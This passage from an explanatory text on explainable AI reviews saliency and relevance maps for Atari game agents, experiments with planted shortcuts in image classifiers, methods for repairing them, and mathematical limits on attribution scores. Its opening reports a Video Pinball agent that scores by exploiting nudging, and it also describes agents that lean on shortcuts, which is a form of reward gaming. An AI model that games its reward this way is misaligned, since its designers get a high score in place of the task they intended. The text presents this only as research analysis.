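It seems wrong to call nudging "cheating" when the game's rules allow it. Unlike the copyright tag on the horse photographs, nudging causes the success. The agent's strategy is valid and quite clever if the task is to score highly in this version of Video Pinball, but if its designers wanted it to learn pinball as people play it, they rewarded the wrong thing. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a similar agent in another game, which circled a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets every time they reappeared.

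### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further or more direct experimental evidence for only 3 of the claims.

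Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another was that the agent in a racing game was celebrating in advance when it had only 13 cars left to pass. By contrast, Raghuram Annasamy and Katia Sycara tested their suspicion that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They placed an extra pellet right next to the agent, which went past without eating it.

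Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state what is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims on agents they had trained. Most saliency methods blur or mask part of the picture, which can produce frames that would never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues avoided this by using ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers change the state of the game.

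The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The tunnel was highly salient in the original frame. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the wall of bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the left. They also mirrored the whole scene, but the saliency still didn't follow the tunnel and depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

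The next test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Perhaps the agent was using the score to tell how far along its route it was. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, and often died early, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same.

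The paper concludes that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. Its text says that only one of the four correlations between changes in object saliency and changes in reward was statistically significant, although its own figures show that three were. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because even the strongest correlation, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

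The map was partly right, however. It highlighted the score, and changing the score did affect how well the agent played. But the map couldn't show what the agent used the score for, or which changes to the score would most harm its play.

The last claim was that the Amidar agent watched out for enemies close to it, since nearby enemies seemed to be more salient. The evidence from 1,000 frames of ordinary play was weak. One of the three saliency methods found modest correlations between distance and saliency in the expected direction for all five enemies, between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the relationship nearly disappeared for all three methods. Something else in the game had probably made enemies salient when they were near.

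Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Researchers still use the maps widely, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works under that heading.

### Whether the rebuttal reaches the DQN

These tests don't directly refute Lapuschkin and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues trained their agents with A2C, an algorithm that learns both which actions to prefer and how good a situation is. They tested gradient maps, blurring and the masking of whole objects, but not LRP. The Breakout test measured where the saliency went, not where the agent sent the ball. If saliency is a poor guide to behaviour, its failure to follow the tunnel is weak evidence that the agent wouldn't have aimed there.

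The claim they tested was also broader than necessary. Lapuschkin and colleagues' agents dug tunnels at the sides of the wall. An agent that could use only side tunnels would have a narrow skill, but that skill would be enough for an ordinary game of Breakout.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, help to fill this gap. They used LRP to compare four learning algorithms on Breakout, including both DQN and A2C, with ten agents for each and the same network design throughout. They added up the relevance on each object and tracked it during training. To test the maps, they then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

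Δr = (score after change − original score) / original score,

so −1 means that the agent scored nothing and 0 means that the change made no difference.

| Algorithm | Relevance on bricks | Final score | Δr after recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | near −1 |
| QR-DQN, a variant of DQN | about 60% | about 400 | near −1 |
| A2C | about 20% | about 400 | near 0 |
| PPO, a relative of A2C | about 20% | about 400 | near 0 |

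Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks, both of which received little relevance, affected none of the agents. Three other saliency methods also found that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. So the maps correctly predicted which agents would fail and which changes would cause it, doing much better than in Atrey and colleagues' tests. The results also suggest that we can't assume a DQN would respond to a moved tunnel as an A2C agent did.

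This gives only limited support to the original reading of Breakout. Recolouring the bricks tests whether an agent relies on them, but not whether it aims at the gaps between them. A person with a strategy for the bricks would still be able to play if the bricks changed colour. In these experiments, relevance returned to the bricks late in training, and this was a sign of fragility, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues had taken a similar shift towards the tunnel as a sign of advanced play.

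Beylier and colleagues also tested whether relevance maps could predict agents' choices. They trained A2C agents on a version of Pong, a simple tennis game, with two balls. In one variant the second ball was worthless, and in another the agent earned rewards for hitting it. They gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. For agents trained with the worthless ball, the maps still showed some relevance on that ball, and the agents sometimes played it.

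### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Ordinary Pong has a shortcut that a sensible-looking map can hide. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is nearly always a good guide to the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to position themselves by the opponent instead of the ball.

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, describe an agent that reached the maximum score. Its map for one position seemed to show that it was returning the ball past the opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent moved down and missed the ball, which was still visible.

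Performance in Pong also drops when the opponent's paddle stays visible but stops moving after it hits the ball. This test avoids the objection that a screen with only one paddle is so unusual that any network might fail on it. An agent that followed the ball would have no trouble with the change, and most people would find the game easier.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maps for such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which is everything a good player would watch. The opponent's paddle does affect the output, so the maps aren't wrong, but a person who sees it highlighted may wrongly assume that the agent is looking for a gap to aim at. Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game can expose the shortcut.

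Researchers can still get the right idea from saliency maps. In 2017, Samuel Greydanus and colleagues suspected from such maps that a Pong agent had adapted too closely to its opponent. Their claim was one of the untested ones in Atrey and colleagues' survey, and it is close to what the later tests found.

Explanation methods would be easier to judge on a complicated system whose workings we already knew. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) offer the Atari console as such a system. They rebuilt it in software so that researchers can calculate gradients through it, and their version reproduces the memory and the screen exactly in all 64 games they tested. Researchers could use an explanation method to identify which part of a game's code produced a pixel, and then check the answer. However, a method that passed this test might still fail on a network that had learned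 to play.

### From attending to planning

Researchers often say that an agent "attends to" an object when the object's relevance is high. For the tunnel, high relevance means only that its pixels contribute to a Q-value. To show that the agent aims at tunnels, researchers would have to move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes into its new position. Neither Lapuschkin and colleagues nor Atrey and colleagues report that count.

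Saying that an agent plans is an even stronger claim, because a planner chooses a move for what it will lead to. Some chess programs plan explicitly by working through possible continuations. The Breakout agent is a DQN, which has no such procedure. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it "has to plan ahead many steps", but its training can explain the tunnel without such a procedure, because moves that led to tunnels were followed by high scores, which raised those moves' Q-values.

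We could tell the two apart by making the bricks at the top of the wall worth no points. A player who dug tunnels to reach those bricks would stop once she learned of the change. A trained DQN with frozen weights would presumably keep digging, because the new rule would not alter its Q-values, and its relevance maps would look the same.

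## Tests in which the shortcut was planted

The tag on the horse photographs and the plain strips around the aeroplanes show that explanation methods can reveal shortcuts, but not how often they miss them. To calculate a detection rate, we would need the total number of shortcuts the classifiers had, which nobody knows. We also can't learn much about false alarms from published discoveries, since researchers are unlikely to write a paper about a map that wrongly suggested a shortcut.

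Planting a shortcut avoids both problems. Researchers add a feature to the training pictures of one class, train a model, and check by experiment that it relies on the feature, so they know what a good explanation should reveal. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for instance, researchers used pictures of dogs, ships and cars, and put a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog pictures. They trained a separate network for each of 17 proportions of marked dog pictures, from none to all, and tested whether each network classified a ship with the square as a dog.

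### Tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Its hypothetical example is an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. The experiment tested whether explanations would help her find out.

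The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They altered the training pictures of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on the "pre-puberty" class.

To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. The network's spurious score is the fraction of these pictures that it then moved to the altered class. They counted a network as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. For example, if they added the tag to 200 X-rays, a reliant network would change its answer to "pre-puberty" for more than 170 of them, and a normal one for fewer than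 20. Because this check is an intervention, it doesn't depend on any explanation method. But it leaves out networks that rely on a signal only some of the time, which may be more common in practice.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based ways of making a saliency map. The simplest is the gradient itself, which sensitivity analysis also uses. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They chose these methods because they had done best in an earlier study. They did not test LRP, so their numbers don't apply directly to the maps that exposed the horse tag.

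### Detection and false alarms

They judged the maps by three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** compares a reliant network's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that a reliant and a normal network produce for a picture with no tag. A high score is bad, because nothing in the reliant network's map would alert anyone.
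- **False alarm** compares the maps that the two networks produce for a tagged picture. A high score is bad, because the normal network would look as guilty as the reliant one.

The scores measure how alike two maps look, with 1 for identical maps. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

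| Method | Known signal, tag | Known signal, blur | Concern, tag | Concern, blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

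The maps highlighted tags fairly well but blur badly. No method scored above 0.35 on known-signal detection for blur in any of the three collections. This isn't surprising, since a blurred background has no object for a map to highlight.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps wouldn't reveal an unknown tag. Yet three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which on their scale means that the two networks' maps looked quite different even without a tag in the picture. That difference may have nothing to do with the tag, because any two networks that start training from different weights may produce different maps. Comparing pairs of normal networks would have helped settle this. The engineer has only one network, so she couldn't compare maps between networks at all.

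The worst result comes from a variant of the false-alarm measure that compares a normal network's map of a tagged picture with the ideal map of the tag. Comparing this score with the known-signal score shows how much more the tag stands out when a network relies on it. In each pair below, the first number is for a network that relies on the tag and the second is for a normal one.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
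|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

For dogs, the maps are almost useless for telling the two networks apart. The gradient map matches the tag slightly better when the network ignores the tag. The tag's sharp edges and strong contrast may show up in a gradient map whether or not the network uses them. False alarms also have mathematical causes, such as features that a model uses only to cancel out noise. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* included a different test for false alarms, using pictures made by pasting objects into unrelated scenes, and found that no method was best on all its measures.

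### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce maps. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". The user collects pictures that contain the concept, finds the direction in the network's activity that separates them from other pictures, and measures how the score for a class changes along that direction. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as the concept, TCAV showed that the network relied on them. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only parts of the hand, the results for networks that relied on a shortcut and normal networks were too similar to tell apart. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the maps, however.

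The other kind uses influence functions, which estimate which training pictures most affected an answer. If the engineer enters a tagged X-ray and most of the top training pictures also have tags, she has good reason to be suspicious. But she has to enter a tagged X-ray and notice that the results share tags. People often judge such rankings by counting how many of the top pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. This count went up for the networks that relied on the shortcut, so an engineer who used it would have trusted the faulty network more.

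Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but can't reliably reveal an unexpected one. This seems right for TCAV, because nobody can ask about a concept they haven't thought of. With maps, though, an engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may still look at pictures that have one, and the cause-for-concern measure assumes that they look only at pictures without one. About a fifth of the PASCAL horse photographs had the copyright tag, so someone who looked at the maps for ten of them at random would have had only an 11% chance of seeing none with the tag (0.8^10). If only one photograph in a hundred had the tag, the chance would have been 90%.

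This part of the argument also applies to LRP, because no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, however well the method works.

### What people did with the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge a classifier of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants were told about possible shortcuts and others were not. They saw the classifier's answers, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

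| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and were given TCAV clearly rejected the network that relied on the shortcut. SmoothGrad's maps had highlighted the tag quite well in the numerical tests, but they didn't lead even people who knew what might be wrong to reject the network, so a map that highlights the right place may not persuade the person looking at it.

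The ratings offer some, though weak, evidence that the explanations helped. Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating of the reliant network from 4 to 3 and left the normal one at 4. That drop would be useful if it led an engineer to investigate further, which it might. But people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw no explanation rated the reliant network higher than the normal one, which makes no sense as a judgement of quality. If ratings can differ by a point for no good reason, the explanations may not have caused the drop.

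The earlier user studies that Adebayo and colleagues discuss also had mixed results. One, by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues, did use LRP. The LRP maps helped people understand an image classifier but did little to help them predict the classifier's answers on new pictures. In another study, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people struggled to find a house-price model's mistakes, even though the model was a simple weighted sum and they could see all the weights.

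### A program that reads the maps

People may overlook information that is present in an explanation. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut. The explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

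The researchers used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole picture as the shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 reliant networks and 100 clean ones. They trained the judge on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 60. The explanations were Integrated Gradients maps, influential training pictures, and concepts extracted from the network's activity.

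| Collection and signal | Maps | Influential pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the methods did better than guessing. In 3dshapes, the judge perfectly identified which networks relied on the square, even from maps of pictures that had no square and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these maps.

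They also found a weakness in Adebayo and colleagues' measures. They created ideal maps that highlighted exactly what each network used, and random maps that contained only noise. The ideal maps scored 1.00 on known-signal detection, but the random maps scored 0.97. Their own score separated the two much better, giving the ideal maps 0.82 and the random maps 0.51. So a high similarity score means little unless we know what a useless map would score on the same pictures. The comparison between reliant and normal networks is less affected by this problem, because both scores come from the same pictures and the same ideal map.

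Adebayo and colleagues concluded that explanations are ineffective for unknown shortcuts, while Cardozo and colleagues found that some may be effective, but the two teams measured different things. Adebayo's team tested whether the maps looked suspicious and whether people rejected the network. Cardozo's team tested whether the explanations differed at all between two groups of networks. They also trained their judge on 140 networks, each labeled as reliant on a shortcut or not, and the shortcut was the same one the judge later had to detect. An engineer who could train 70 networks to rely on a particular shortcut would already know what it was. To show that this approach can find unknown shortcuts, researchers would have to train the judge on some shortcuts and test it on others.

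### Whether grouping maps avoids the problem

SpRAy avoids part of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues raised. It groups the relevance maps of all the pictures in a class by similarity, so nobody has to choose a tagged picture. But a person still has to interpret the groups, and SpRAy may miss a shortcut that a whole class shares, such as the tag on Adebayo and colleagues' pre-puberty X-rays.

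Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on five tasks with known shortcuts. For four, they made two collections of 1,000 pictures each. In one collection, the misleading feature matched the class 98% of the time, so only 8 training pictures in each class went against the pattern. In the other, the feature was rare in one class and evenly split in the other class. The fifth task used 1,507 pictures of ovarian follicles that already contained a shortcut.

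| Task | Shortcut | Groups found by SpRAy |
|---|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | Nearly all correct in both versions |
| Is the person smiling? | Boldness of a watermark | Partly correct in one version, unusable in the other |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | Unusable in both versions |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | Partly correct in one version, only one class usable in the other |
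| Is the follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | Between 63% and 97% correct, depending on the group |

The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's original success was finding a copyright tag. In this test, every face had a watermark, and only its boldness varied. In the version that partly worked, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, including only 6 of the 10 that belonged there. A person looking through those 30 might well have noticed the watermark, so labelling each picture correctly is a harder test than discovering that a shortcut exists.

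In other ways the test was easier than real life. Delzer and Bender already knew the shortcut while they tried different layers and settings. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so they drew most of the groups by hand on a plot of the maps. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could have repeated their results.

SpRAy also found two patterns that nobody had planted. Some of the tissue pictures had a black bar across them, and all of these were in the healthy class. The faces in the blond task tended to form groups by background colour instead of gender. These results counted as failures because SpRAy had missed the planted shortcut, but the data may contain other shortcuts, and an engineer would want to know about the black bar. Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the networks relied on either feature, so we can't tell whether these were real discoveries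 or false alarms.

A recent experiment with sound had better results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in recordings, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method looks for concepts that recur in the parts of the recordings that explanations pick out. It clearly described three of the four shortcuts, but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. This is promising, but with only four shortcuts, we can't say much about how often the method would fail.

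Another approach is to generate suspected shortcuts automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system for text classifiers in which a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so researchers can check exactly where the pattern occurs. Another language model then edits texts to test whether the classifier's answer depends on the pattern. A suspected shortcut is much easier to test than an unknown one, but the system can only test a shortcut if the language model proposes it.

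### Correcting a known shortcut

Delzer and Bender mainly wanted to compare ways of repairing networks. Before any repair, their networks had high validation accuracy. The network trained on the tissue pictures with the 98% pattern classified 99% of the validation pictures correctly, but those pictures had the same pattern. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of class and colour cast, it was right only 55.3% of the time. A network that relied entirely on the colour cast would score 50%, because it would be right about only two of the four combinations.

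They compared five repairs:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of each combination.
- **Group DRO** continues training the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations it does worst on.
- **P-ClArC** is the method by Anders and colleagues that removes the shortcut's direction from the network's activity.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction, but continues training with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
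- **CFKD** alters each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then says whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label.

These are the average accuracies over the four combinations. Every method had correct information about which pictures had the misleading feature, except CFKD, which doesn't need it. "98%" marks the version with the stronger pattern.

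| Task | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 98% | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smiling, 98% | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Blond, 98% | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Tissue, 98% | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, other version | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

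CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine collections, and the methods that use explanations generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. But CFKD had an important advantage. Its teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert. In practice, the expert would have to judge about 4,000 altered pictures for a collection of 1,000. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. DFR had only 32 pictures to learn from in most of the tasks, and the network had usually memorised them already. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 372.

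Repairs also depend on how well the shortcut is detected. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's groups instead of the correct information, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than with no repair. Choosing the best settings was also difficult because, for most tasks, the validation set had only two pictures of each rare combination, so a network's accuracy on that combination could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

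The most recent proposal removes the shortcut from the data instead of the network. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe each picture as a sum of simple patterns from a fixed dictionary, such as short strokes. Any part of the picture that the patterns don't capture goes into a remainder, so the sum is exact and the network's answer doesn't change. Their method, DictXAI, then divides the relevance among the patterns. If r_i is the relevance of pixel i, x_i is its value and c_ij is the part of that value that comes from pattern j, then the relevance of pattern j is

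R_j = Σ_i (c_ij / x_i) r_i.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 1, with 0.8 coming from a watermark pattern and 0.2 from a pen stroke. If the pixel's relevance is 5, the watermark receives 4 of it and the stroke receives 1. An ordinary map would show only the total of 5.

To test this, Schnake and colleagues put a watermark on every training picture of a 6 in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places, or a small signature. In the test pictures, it was equally common on all the digits. The researchers ranked the patterns by how much of each pattern's relevance fell on the watermark, removed the highest-ranked patterns from the training pictures, and trained new networks.

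At its best, DictXAI came within 0.7 percentage points of a network trained without watermarks when the watermark was a stripe, matched it when the watermark was a dotted line, and came within 0.2 points when it was a signature. These results required removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns, while the same procedure with LRP worked best after removing 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels. Four other methods failed to improve on the original network for the stripe and the dotted line. Removing whole pixels or patches leaves visible gaps, which a new network can learn to use as another shortcut.

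These results are impressive for a repair, but the best amount to remove was the one that gave the highest test accuracy, and an engineer without a balanced test set couldn't identify it. The researchers also gave every method a mask marking exactly where the watermark was, which an engineer could draw only after finding the watermark.

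## Mathematical limits on what relevance scores can show

The experiments with planted shortcuts tested particular methods on particular networks, so they leave open whether a different method would do better. Mathematical results can be more general. Some apply to every method that meets certain conditions, and others explain why scores can mislead even when calculated correctly.

### Scores that add up

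Conservation, the property that LRP's scores add up to the network's output, rules out very few ways of assigning scores. In the small network worked through earlier, two LRP rules satisfied it but gave different scores. A method that assigned the whole output to the top left pixel of every photograph would also satisfy it.

Researchers have proposed further conditions, called axioms, to narrow the choice. One is that a feature (a single input, such as a pixel) must score zero if it can never affect the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying a standard set of axioms tend to give similar scores. If two such methods agree about a photograph, that is therefore only weak evidence that either is right, because the agreement may come from their shared axioms.

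### An input that cancels noise

Relevance scores can mislead even when the model does nothing but subtract one number from another. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example that Stefan Haufe and others devised in 2014. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The right answer, s, is either 1 or −1, and the model has to work it out from two inputs:

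- x₁ = s + d
- x₂ = d

Here d is random noise unrelated to s. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves exactly s. Suppose d is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3. A model with only x₁ could do no better than use the sign of x₁, which would be right about 63% of the time. A model with only x₂ could do no better than guess, and would be right half the time.

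Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical link with the answer, but it improves predictions by removing noise from an input that does. These are the scores that two LRP rules give when the right answer is 1:

| Noise d | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Basic rule | Positive-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 and −3 | 1 and 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 and 3 | 0 and 1 |

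In the second row, the basic rule counts the only informative input as evidence against the right answer, and the positive-part rule gives all the credit to the noise. A model that stopped using x₂ would get much worse at its task, even though x₂ has no statistical link with the answer. Someone who knew that x₂ had no such link would probably suspect a shortcut like the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but that tag is statistically linked with horses. Using a suppressor is also risky, because the model would get worse if the noise in the two inputs stopped matching.

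A suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative input. In Wilming and colleagues' general version, the informative input and the suppressor contain noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear model then gives the suppressor −cσ₁/σ₂ times the weight of the informative input. If σ₁ is 2, σ₂ is 1 and c is 0.8, the suppressor gets 1.6 times the weight of the informative input, with the opposite sign.

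*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model would use a patient's age to judge whether her blood pressure was unusual, although age alone doesn't indicate whether she is ill. An image model could use lighting or weather in the same way.

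A similar problem arises in hiring. If a model gives weight to applicants' sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing an effect of sex from another input so that sex does not influence the final answer. A regulator can't tell from the relevance score which is happening.

Removing a feature doesn't settle the matter either. Without x₂, the model's accuracy would drop from 100% to 63%, which would seem to confirm that x₂ is informative. The result also depends on what the experimenter changes. If s is 1 and the noise goes from 3 to 5, both inputs rise and the output stays at 1. If she changes only x₂ from 3 to 5, the output falls to −1. The first result suggests that the output doesn't depend on the noise and the second that it does, and both conclusions are correct for the change tested.

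Nobody knows how often this happens in practice. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods rated suppressors as important, but it cautions that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

### What would make a score correct

Haufe and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, an explanation method used to check models or make discoveries should give importance only to features statistically associated with the right answer. They report that gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LIME (which fits a simple model around a single input) all fail this standard because they can give importance to suppressors, which have no such association.

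Haufe and colleagues blame the way researchers develop explainability methods, which is usually to invent an algorithm first and then look for uses for it. LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm in effect became the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues want developers to find out what users need to know and turn it into a formal problem before designing a method. Developers would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on artificial data for which they know the right explanation.

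An engineer looking for shortcuts could fairly reply that relevance scores describe the model, not the world, and that the model in the example does use x₂. If x₂ came from a sensor and the sensor broke, the model would fail, and the engineer needs to know that. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they warn against concluding that a model is faulty because a feature that shouldn't matter has a high score.

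Pattern, the alternative they recommend, has the opposite weakness. It scores each feature by how it varies with the model's output, so in the example x₁ gets a positive score and x₂ gets zero. But if one wolf classifier uses the snow, another uses only the animal, and wolves usually stand in snow, both classifiers will mostly answer "wolf" when there is snow. Pattern will then give the snow a high score in both cases, which is little help in finding out which classifier relied on the shortcut. The snow also meets Haufe and colleagues' minimum standard, since it has a statistical association with wolves.

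One view is that no single explanation can answer every question. A regulator, a doctor and a developer may each need to know something different about the same model. If so, a method can be correct for one purpose and wrong for another, and a claim that it "explains" a model is incomplete until someone says which question the method answers.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, start with a specific question: how would the output respond if a feature changed within some range around its present value? Their main theorem has four premises:

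- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a baseline, such as a black picture.
- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own.
- **A rich class of models.** The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including those made of straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.
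- **A distant baseline.** At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.

Integrated Gradients satisfies the first two premises, as does SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if all four premises hold, then for any score and any behaviour within the range, some model has both.

Three models with a single input show how this can happen. Suppose the input is a pixel's brightness, with a value of 10 and a baseline of 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 10 minus the output at 0.

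| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 10 | Behaviour near 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | Flat | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | Rises by 5 per unit | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | Flat | 0 |

Models A and B have the same score, although a small change in brightness has no effect on A and a large effect on B. Models A and C behave identically near 10 but have different scores.

Now suppose an engineer decides to suspect a feature whenever its score is above 3. Her rule's sensitivity is the chance that it catches a model that depends on the feature, and its specificity is the chance that it clears one that doesn't, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem says that

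specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it does as well as any rule based on the score alone.

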